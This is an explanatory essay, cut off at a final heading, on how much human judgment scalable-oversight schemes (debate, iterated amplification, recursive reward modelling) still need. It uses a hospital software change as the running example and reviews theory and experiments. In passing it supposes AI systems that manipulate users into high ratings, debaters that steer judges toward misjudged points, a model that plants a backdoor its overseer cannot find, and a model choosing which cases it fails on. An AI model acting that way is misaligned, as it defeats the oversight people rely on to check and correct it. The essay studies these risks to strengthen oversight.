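# How much human judgment debate and iterated amplification still need

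## How debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling work

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker supervisor, usually a person, can judge the work of a stronger AI model, one that knows things the supervisor does not or can follow reasoning the supervisor cannot. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are three such methods. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of the model. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants and then use them to help grade the next, more capable system.

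Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018, and a group based mainly at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. Researchers have since tried out debate with human and AI judges. Amplification and recursive reward modelling are still mostly proposals, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists both among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

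### Why direct grading fails

Training a model requires a training signal, which is a measure of how well the model has done. For a game of Go, a program can supply the signal by counting the score. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal by demonstrating the task (labelling images, for instance) or grading what the model produces. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe tasks that are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot carry out such a task or take in enough of it to grade an attempt. People could judge an attempt by its results, but this is slow. If the task is to choose between two designs for a public transit system, each new data point about a system's long-term health takes ten years to arrive.

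Size is only one obstacle to human review. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions output too technical for most people to read, such as raw machine code, and actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds speed as another obstacle, since an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work.

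People who grade work they cannot check will reward whatever looks good to them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalises the problem with a function f that gives the answer people would truly want to each question x. The function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. A grader who cannot compute f(x) cannot tell the right answer from a wrong one that looks equally good, so the grades do not train the model to prefer the right answer and may even train it to prefer the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to maximise user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The agent might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

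In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) order tasks by how much help a human grader needs. A person can do some tasks unaided. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot do but can recognise when done well. On tasks where the grader needs more help, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and the person may need still more help to judge it. Debate continues this chain of criticism until the person can decide.

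### Debate

The players are two AI systems, called debaters, and a judge, who in the original proposal is human. The game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.

The game is zero-sum, and each debater trains to maximise its own probability of winning. The judge follows a written instruction, for which Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In this original form, each debater may choose any answer to defend, including its opponent's, so neither is required to mislead the judge. Later experiments often assign sides, and many compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces to work by Michael and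 others in 2023. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and takes questions from the judge.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, which is hard for the judge to assess with nothing to compare it to. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would probably side with him. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska now looks right, until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have settled on an answer twice while missing a relevant fact. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns.

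The full case for a destination is a large tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and a debate follows a single path from the top of that tree to the bottom. Most of what someone could say about Alaska and Bali therefore never comes up, including that Bali has nicer beaches and that Alaska is pleasant in summer. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" by proposing Hawaii, the judge should have given the win to Bob, since Bali was already enough to beat Alaska.

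The path ends at the leaf claim, a small claim that the judge must settle without further argument. In the holiday debate, this is the claim about expedited passports. The judge decides the whole debate on that claim. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an introductory post, explains why. Bob could attack any part of Alice's argument, and he chose the part he thought weakest. If that part holds, he presumably could not have done better elsewhere. This inference requires strong debaters, because a weak one might miss the real flaw and attack something sound.

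The same logic is easier to see in Go. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, recommends a move, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with its best countermove, the first copy can reply, and the two can play to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score. Debaters can also be trained as AlphaZero was, through self-play, with one network taking both sides and improving as its opponent does.

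Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They reason that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a faulty step, and the honest debater needs to find only one. The dishonest debater must then defend that step, usually with more false statements that can be attacked in turn. If the claim is true, there is reason to hope that honesty is the best strategy for both players, meaning that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised judge with limited computing power, optimal debate can settle questions thought to be far harder than any the judge could answer alone. With human judges, they treat the central claim as an empirical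 matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

The original paper adjusts the game for several practical cases. When the question or answer is too long for a person to read, such as a 100-page summary of an economic policy, the debaters reveal only the small parts relevant to their dispute. A debater may also answer that a question is too hard to settle, but must then win the argument that ignorance is justified. Otherwise, it could avoid every question this way. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, since the debates serve to shape that answer during training.

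### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that H is training to answer questions. Given a question Q, H asks a copy of X a helpful subquestion, then uses the reply to think of another. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes an answer A to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined system of H and the copies of X. *Amplification* is the step from X to this slower but more capable system.

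Decomposition means breaking a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the amplification method, gives an example from network security. A person could split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person could then keep splitting these until they reach tasks as small as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious, which a person can do unaided. A base-case question is one like this, which the human answers without breaking it up.

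The second step is distillation. X trains on the questions and answers that the team has produced, and learns to give similar answers directly, without a human or subquestions, which is faster than consulting the team. Many people call the whole method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, after *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's ideas.

Then the loop repeats. At the start, X answers at random and cannot help H, so H can answer only base-case questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X has mastered, and X learns from these answers in turn. H stays the same throughout while X improves. H working with copies of X is always somewhat better than X alone, so X has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues remark that even if ten copies working together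 did only 10% better than one, the difference would still be a usable training signal.

Because H's time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies. H′ then produces most of the training data in H's place. H continues to supply new examples, because the replies H receives change as X improves. They expect H′ to need far less data than X would need to learn the full task from a human expert, since H′ learns only how to divide questions and combine the replies.

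The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the smaller answers, and nothing in this loop checks X's answers against an outside standard. In the transit example, H might ask how the two designs compare on usefulness, cost and risks. To combine the replies, H has to decide how to trade delay against money and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these preferences along with the facts.

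This training aims at an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. Consulting the machine is in effect consulting a copy of oneself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The result is an infinite tree of copies, each of whom handles a modest piece of the problem and passes the rest down. Such a tree could play perfect chess by giving every possible continuation to a different copy. A real model cannot match that, because it has to compress the tree's work into one quick computation. It approximates HCH only as far as distillation succeeds, and it may reach its answers quite differently from the people in the tree.

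### Recursive reward modelling

A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would rate an outcome. Its ratings serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out behaviour and does more of whatever earns reward. This saves labour, because an agent may need far more attempts to learn a task than a person could rate. It also allows agents to be trained on tasks that people could not do themselves, because the person judges only the results and the agent has to work out which actions lead to good ones. Leike and colleagues base the approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

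If a task is complex enough, evaluating the results also becomes too hard. Recursive reward modelling deals with this by training agents to help the evaluator. People first train an agent A₁ on a task whose results they can judge alone. A₁ then helps them evaluate outcomes while they train A₂, which helps them train A₃, and so on. An agent might help by summarising a large amount of material, supplying background facts, examining the new agent's inner workings, or solving a smaller problem that the person has split off.

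To properly reward an agent that is learning to write fantasy novels, a person would have to read and assess each novel, which is slow and expensive. Assistants can summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the flow of the prose. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling. For an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, the assistant would act as a peer reviewer, checking whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported.

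Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which every manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. As the chain of agents grows longer, the human's share of the evaluation becomes smaller and more general, and more of the detail is left to assistants that have earned trust. The human still has to divide the evaluation into parts and combine the assistants' findings into one rating. The division has to cover everything that matters, because if the rating ignores some aspect, the new agent may push it in an arbitrary direction.

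### What the schemes have in common

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano and colleagues use imitation. Debate is also closely related to amplification, and Irving and colleagues came up with it while trying to understand amplification better. All three methods reduce a question that is too hard for a person to easier ones, until the person can answer what remains. The assumption behind this is usually called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time, and compares this to how a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

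In amplification, the human (or H′, imitating the human) chooses the subquestions, and independent copies of the model answer them. In debate, the debaters choose which subquestion to pursue next, and each has a stake in the final result. The two methods can therefore need very different numbers of steps. Suppose a person wants to find the best of about a thousand holiday destinations but can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs a tree with roughly ten levels of pairwise comparisons. Debate needs two statements, because one debater names a destination and the other has a single chance to name a better one.

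The three schemes also reduce human work in the same way, by training a model to replace the human most of the time. Amplification uses H′ for this, and recursive reward modelling uses the reward model. For debate, Irving and colleagues propose a model that learns to predict the judge's verdicts and then decides most debates. Human decisions still reach the trained system through the examples these models learn from. A scheme's residual judgment is the set of decisions it leaves to a human after giving all its help, whether the human makes them case by case or only in those examples.

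## The points at which a human still decides

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it is safe to deploy a 40,000-line software change that rewrites how staff log in to patient records. No reviewer can keep the whole change in mind. If this question comes up while a model trains under each of the three schemes, there are eight kinds of act a human might have to perform.

| Act | Debate | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
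|---|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Human | Human | Human, by setting the task |
| Writing the judging instructions | Human | None needed; the standard is implicit in the human's answers | None needed; the standard is implicit in the human's ratings |
| Breaking the question up | Debaters | Human | Human, perhaps with an assistant's proposal |
| Answering base cases | Nobody, apart from the leaf claim | Human | Assistants that people trained earlier |
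| Combining the answers | Debaters, if the judge accepts their summary | Human | Human |
| Settling the leaf claim | Human | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Giving the verdict | Human picks a winner | The combined answer serves as the verdict | Human gives a rating |
| Auditing the result | Human | Human | Human |

Posing the question already takes judgment. Someone has to decide whether "safe" covers only leaks of patient data or also an hour in which doctors cannot log in. Someone also has to choose the other questions the model trains on. In amplification, these must cover every subquestion the human might ask while working out an answer, and Christiano and colleagues make the system designer responsible for this.

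### The software change under each scheme

In the debate, Alice says the change is safe and Bob says it is not. Bob narrows the dispute in four steps. He says the danger is in security, then more specifically in the login code, and then in how sessions expire. Finally, he says sessions never expire because the code stores the expiry time in milliseconds and compares it with a clock that counts seconds. Alice replies that the clock counts milliseconds too. The leaf claim is now about which unit the clock uses, and the judge can settle it from one line of documentation.

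The judge must then turn that finding into a verdict, which is a separate decision. Even if Alice made a dozen good points about the rest of the change, Bob should win because of the clock. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges may find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions. They would also tell the judge to punish a misleading statement that the opponent has exposed, even if the result then fails to answer the original question. Whoever writes the instructions therefore decides how reliably the debater who is right will win. The judge may also have to agree that each step bears on the one above it, for example that sessions which never expire make the whole change unsafe. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, the debaters can argue about that too, in which case it becomes the point the judge settles.

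One serious bug is enough to reject a code change, but the decision is harder when the evidence is many weak signals, such as slightly slow tests and a few odd error messages. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the evidence combines in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

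In amplification, the human H questions copies of the model X instead of listening to opponents. H might ask whether the change does what the hospital intended, opens security holes, could damage stored records, will work on a busy morning, and can be undone. If the answers indicate a moderate security flaw and an easy way to undo the change, H has to decide whether the change is safe overall. Irving and colleagues liken the person who combines the answers to the judge in a debate. Elsewhere in training, H directly answers base-case questions, such as which unit the clock uses. H's part may also shrink as training goes on. Christiano and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable X to suggest subquestions and help combine the answers.

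In recursive reward modelling, the agent in training could be the one that wrote the code change, and the human would grade the change partly on its safety. One assistant looks for security flaws, another runs the tests and summarises the failures, and the human reads their reports and gives a rating. People graded these assistants earlier on easier jobs, so those grades are also part of the human judgment that remains. The human must also notice what nobody has examined, such as possible damage to the stored records. Leike and colleagues propose that one agent divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. The human would then judge a proposed division, which may be easier than inventing one.

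An audit follows these decisions, and debate and amplification help with it less than one might expect. A model trained by debate can give its answer without a debate, so the hospital may see only one system defending one conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept such an answer is in the position of the judge in consultancy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the human and copies of the model together audit the model as it changes during training. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, mentions that auditors may not know the code they are reviewing. They may also struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

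### The tree and the path

Suppose each question about the software change splits into five, and the splitting continues for four levels below the original question. The top four layers then hold 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 questions, and the bottom layer holds 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 base cases. A person working through the full tree would break up each of the 156 questions, later combine the answers for each, and answer the 625 base cases, for a total of 937 tasks. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes the base cases as questions that a smart person can answer in 15 minutes. At that speed, the base cases alone would take nearly four 40-hour weeks.

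A debate over the same tree follows one path of four steps down to one of the 625 bottom questions. The judge settles that question, gives one verdict, and makes at most four further checks, one per step, that the step bears on the one above it. Adding another level to the tree brings the total to 781 questions to break up and combine and 3,125 bottom questions, but adds only one step to the debate.

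The comparison makes debate look better than it should in one respect. The 937 acts would produce an answer even if nobody involved were especially clever, but the single path is only as informative as Bob's search of the other 624 leaves.

### Why training needs only a sample of the tree

In each round of amplification, the human H breaks a single question into pieces, the model X answers the pieces directly, and H combines the answers. Nobody has to work through the full tree of questions, so H's work per round is the same however deep the tree is.

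H also does not have to handle every question on a level, since H′, the model that imitates H, handles most of them. Christiano and colleagues tested the arrangement on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Training took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the stand-in for H. Learning the same tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

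These figures show that a sample can be enough when the method of breaking up a question is regular. They provide little evidence of how reliable people are, because a hand-written program took H's place and every base-case question automatically received the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. H′ also learns only about the kinds of question in the sample. If H never sees a change that moves patient records between databases, H′ has to divide one up without having trained on an example.

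Debate also relies on sampling. Developers can check the model that predicts the judge's verdicts by showing a sample of debates to both the model and a person. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses S for the simulated judge and H for the human judgment that S simulates. H may be an average over several people. Choosing those people is another human decision, and it affects every verdict S gives.

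### Four measures of residual judgment

A claim that a scheme needs little human judgment could mean that few decisions are left to the human, that each one is easy, that an error does little harm, or that an opponent has little control over which decision the human faces. A scheme can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Theorists have mostly studied how many decisions the human must make. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of information a judge must inspect. For problems that debate can efficiently decide, this count grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts calls to a human-judgment oracle, a function that formally represents a person by returning their answer to any question. Neither count includes the work of writing the instructions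 that determine which questions the person receives. A low count is also not enough by itself, since direct grading needs only one decision per answer, but that decision is too hard.

Questions at the bottom of a decomposition tree can still be hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgment is systematically flawed. Breaking up a fuzzy task can leave pieces that are fuzzy too. In the hospital example, the question of the clock's unit is crisp, but another leaf might be how much a week of successful tests reveals about behaviour under attack. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition still helps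 as long as people judge each piece more reliably than the whole, but how often this holds in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

How much damage an error does depends on where it happens. If H wrongly answers the base-case question about the clock, the mistake has to pass through four rounds of combining before it reaches the top, and it may conflict with other answers on the way. The same mistake by a debate judge decides the debate. It also rewards everything the winner said, because feedback in debate covers the whole game, while in amplification it covers one step. Occasional random slips do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over thousands of training examples, but the model learns a systematic error, which most people make on the same question. In recursive reward modelling, an error in training one assistant might also lead to larger errors in the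 next agent. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors accumulate or the training can dampen them.

The opponent's choice can undo a good result on the other three measures. Suppose people would misjudge 1% of the 625 leaves, or about six. A judge who received a random leaf would be wrong in one debate out of a hundred, but Bob picks the leaf. If the change is safe, he needs only one leaf where people would wrongly side with him, and if he can find it, the judge may be wrong nearly every time. The alignment team at UK AISI raises the same concern about mathematical guarantees that a trained system will succeed on all but a small fraction of cases. Standard theory treats the failures as random, but an advanced model might be able to control which cases it fails on.

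An opponent may also influence how the judge sees the chosen question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of truthful evidence can change how people interpret it. Bob could quote the documentation accurately but place the quote next to an example that makes the judge misread the unit. Amplification is designed without an opponent, but H still depends on what X writes in its replies.

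These measures can conflict. Splitting the hospital's question one level further should make each leaf easier to judge, but also gives Bob 3,125 leaves to choose from instead of 625.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

People sometimes call the human's remaining share irreducible, and the word can mean three different things.

A human decides in the strictest sense when no protocol could remove the decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that in the formal theory of debate, human judgments define what counts as correct. If nobody consulted the human, nothing would connect the answers to that standard. Christiano and colleagues say much the same of amplification, which has no external objective to learn from. For the hospital, a human must decide in this sense how much disruption is acceptable in return for better security. Whether the clock counts in seconds or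 milliseconds doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and a program could test it.

Other decisions are irreducible only in the sense that no known protocol removes them. Bowkis and colleagues include combining related evidence among these. For example, ten test reports may all support deployment but rely on the same assumption that the test data resemble real patient records. Treating the reports as independent evidence would make the change look much safer than it is, and existing schemes cannot satisfactorily correct for this. Later protocols may remove this decision too. Choosing subquestions looked like the human's job in amplification until debate gave it to an opponent. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could do the same by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

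Lastly, people may want to keep a decision even if a machine could make it well. A model might predict perfectly whether the hospital's director would accept a small risk to patient records, and patients could still reasonably want the director to decide and to answer for the result. More accurate predictions would not satisfy them, because their concern is who has the authority to decide. Leike and colleagues leave the related question of whose preferences an agent should follow outside the scope of their proposal, though they call its importance obvious.

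## Who breaks the question into parts

Choosing the questions is a judgment that the human H can get wrong. To decide whether the hospital's software change is safe, H asked five questions, about purpose, security, stored records, busy mornings and undoing the change. Suppose the change also stops a separate pharmacy system from reading prescriptions, because that system relied on the old login. None of the five questions covers other systems, so H's conclusion would be wrong even if every copy of X answered its question correctly and H combined the answers correctly.

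In amplification, H or H′ decides how to divide the question, while in debate the debaters do. Bob has a reason to bring up the pharmacy system because it defeats Alice's answer. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives a reason to take the choice away from H, which is that H may not be clever enough to find a good way of dividing the question, even if one exists. The judge in a debate only has to decide whether the proposed parts would settle the whole question. That is less work than inventing the parts, but experiments with people suggest it is still easy to get wrong.

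### The factored cognition hypothesis

Debate and iterated amplification both rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that every question too hard to answer directly has easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original question. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that ran several early experiments on the idea, describes the parts as "small and mostly independent tasks".

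The hypothesis differs from ordinary division of labour in requiring the subtasks to be independent. Engineers who design the battery of an electric car know that they are working on a car, and they can ask the steering team a question. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, sets a stricter standard, in which someone who knows nothing about the wider problem must be able to solve each subtask. For example, part of a hard physics problem should make sense to a person who has never seen the whole problem and does not know that it concerns physics.

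At every level of difficulty, the subquestions must also be easier than the question they came from. If H cannot split the questions at one level into subquestions that the current X can answer, progress may stop there, even if easier and harder questions split well.

It is not obvious what "easier" means outside arithmetic. Christiano tries out a definition in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines a person who picks questions at random, using a mixture of harmless strategies, and writes µ(Q) for the probability that the person picks question Q. The complexity of Q is then

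k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of the N subquestions that would come up in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ can come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, its probability satisfies

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum. If each question has 16 subquestions, someone who sees only Q′ should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent. A question about when some event happened easily meets this condition, because it could be part of an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano is sure this is not the right definition and expects a better one to replace it.

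A subquestion becomes simpler by leaving out information about its parent question, but the person answering may need that information. "Which unit does the clock use?" can be answered without that context, but "Is a two-second delay acceptable?" has different answers for the billing office and the emergency department. H can add the missing context, but each addition makes the question longer and more specific, and so less simple.

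### Circular decompositions

A chain of subquestions also has to end. Suppose H receives the question "What is 60 + 60?" and asks a copy "What is 2 × 60?" The copy asks another copy "What is 60 + 60?", and the chain continues until it reaches the step limit. The last copy can't ask anyone, so it guesses 110, and the other copies pass that answer back up to H, who reports it.

Everyone in the chain reasoned correctly about their own step, because 2 × 60 does equal 60 + 60. Raising the limit does not help, because the longer chain ends in the same guess. H also gets no warning, because 110 looks like any other answer.

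People would notice this loop in arithmetic, but other loops are harder to see. To find out whether the login code is safe, H might ask whether a competent reviewer would approve it. To answer that, a copy of X could reasonably ask whether the code is safe. Each copy sees only its own question, so no one can notice that the first question has come back.

Loops of this kind could not form in the amplification experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran, because a program divided each problem and always produced smaller instances of the same problem. A person adding a list of numbers can follow the same rule by first asking for the sum of all but the last number. For a question such as whether a software change is safe, there is no agreed way to tell which of two questions is smaller, so H cannot simply follow a rule that guarantees progress.

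Debate has some protection against circular arguments. Bob sees the whole path and can point out that Alice is defending her first claim with a claim that depends on it. He cannot do so if the circle is longer than the debate, although he might persuade the judge early on that the question cannot be settled in the time available. Another remedy is to deduct points for each further step a debater takes to defend a claim, and to tell the judge not to accept any disputed claim until its defence reaches something the judge can check. A debater with a sound argument loses a few points and then wins, while one going in circles keeps losing points without reaching anything the judge can check. The same rule deals with arguments that go on forever without repeating. It stops a circular argument from producing a confident wrong answer, but if neither debater can reach something the judge can check,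 the judge is left with two unsupported answers and no winner.

### Whether the overseer knows what the model knows

A tree with no circles can still miss something that X knows. If X wrote the software change and put a backdoor in the login code, H needs a tree of questions that reveals it. Christiano calls the general requirement *ascription universality*, which an amplified overseer meets if it is at least as well informed as any simpler computation it might have to judge. He believes that the safety of amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves, meets this requirement.

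*Towards formalizing universality* builds the definition in steps, for an overseer A and a computation C. An observer can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions at all, so the observer has to ascribe beliefs to it from its behaviour. If a chess program gives up a rook, the observer might infer that it "believes" the resulting position is winning. Many such ascriptions are possible, and A has to do better than all the reasonable ones.

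"Better" also needs a definition. A well-informed person can be wrong about a particular fact where an ignorant one happens to be right, so A cannot be expected to win on every single question. Christiano instead takes the viewpoint of an assessor with beliefs 𝔼. Let 𝔼¹ be A's beliefs and 𝔼² the beliefs ascribed to C, where each set gives an expected value for any quantity. 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity Z and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

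𝔼[Z | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[Z] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A dominates C if the assessor keeps trusting A whatever she learns about what A and C believe. For example, if A puts the chance of a data leak at 2% and C's behaviour implies 30%, an assessor who hears both numbers still says 2%. A is ascription universal if it dominates every C when given only slightly more resources than C has. C could not then profit from a secret plan, because the assessor would expect A to know about anything in the plan that mattered.

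Nobody has shown that HCH, debate or any other scheme meets this condition. Part of the difficulty is that Christiano's definition, which he presents as preliminary, does not specify precisely which ascriptions are reasonable. Whether a scheme meets the condition also depends on who is assessing it, because the assessor will not defer to an A that lacks facts she has. For example, a debate that Alice judges can be universal from Paul's viewpoint only if Paul thinks Alice knows everything he knows.

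Some computations also look very hard to dominate. Suppose C searches through many programs, keeps one that predicted past data well, and uses it on new cases. If that program works by ordinary deduction from a few axioms, HCH can check that the axioms explain the past data and then follow the same deductions. But the program might work by filling in a large table of numbers in a way no person would think of. Its success is a reason to trust its predictions, but HCH would also have to work out what each number refers to. A readable argument for why the method works might be much longer than the method, or might not exist. Christiano is more worried about such programs, which simply work, than about AI systems that design other systems for reasons people could follow.

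Debate has the same difficulty. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast that debate is a poor way to extract knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all the data I was trained on". The judge could check such a claim only by going through the data.

### Experiments with people who saw one part

It is easier to test whether people can work in small, separate pieces than to test universality. Between September and November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans ran a relay in which each programmer worked for ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem from the website Project Euler, then handed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. The organisers expected a programmer working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four of them.

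One participant recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step, so reading took the whole turn. Players made progress when an earlier player had left a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because a mistake in one line of code remained to the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

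The low success rate is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players were new to the format, only 25 problems got more than five players, and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone. The relay players also worked one after another on a single growing document, whereas amplification uses a tree of separate questions.

Ought (2020) tested a setup closer to the tree. An expert read a full Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the tree. For each step, they saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations,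 and estimated how likely the claim was to be true on that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim passed only if every step did.

| What the judges had | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 100% (two claims) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

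With the full tree, the procedure accepted one of 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of 24 true ones. These figures are favourable because Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Under another setting, the full tree's overall accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Individual judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results also do not show whether adding subclaims worked better than using quotations alone.

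Under one of the less favourable settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these the judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They did not establish that the political statement was what excited the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges were asked only whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim, which is also what a debate judge has to decide. A debater could have explained the gap in a sentence, but the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed rebuttal only by quotation.

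Other false claims passed because short quotations lacked context. One reviewer called a group of activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made a claim that they were in high school look plausible. The full review showed that they were immature adults, but only through scattered details, such as one character's college degree, that no short quotation could convey. True claims failed for a similar reason, since a reviewer can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

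### Experiments with models

Later experiments had models do some of the subtasks. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* found that working in steps let GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, do arithmetic that it could not do in one go. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could grade each step by reading only the text or summaries that went into it, which was faster than reading the novel.

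The resulting summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people, and many read like lists of events. A fixed procedure divided the books by length, so nobody had to decide what the parts should be. The experiment therefore tested answering and combining more than decomposition. Dividing without judgment also has a drawback, since a detail in the second chapter may matter only because of the ending, which whoever summarises that chapter has not read.

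Models can also help a person who evaluates the whole answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Recursive reward modelling uses assistants in a similar way. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms. But the models could sometimes detect that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, so a person who relied on the written criticisms would have missed some of what the models could detect.

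Models have since become much better at tasks split into small parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and had a language model choose each move in a separate call. The system decided every move by a vote across repeated calls and finished without a mistake. That is a large gain in reliability over the forty-one programmers who could not get rid of one bad line. However, the puzzle has a known method for dividing it into steps, and voting removes only errors that vary from one call to the next.

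In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let the model decide how to divide a long text. It wrote code to search and split the text, then called itself on the pieces, and could handle inputs about a hundred times longer than it could read at once. Together, the two experiments weaken the case that working in small pieces is impractical, and they suggest that H will not have to invent most of the subquestions. They do not test whether H can recognise a bad division, because the researchers could score the results against known answers and the model had no incentive to leave out a subquestion that would expose it.

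### Knowledge that exists only in the whole

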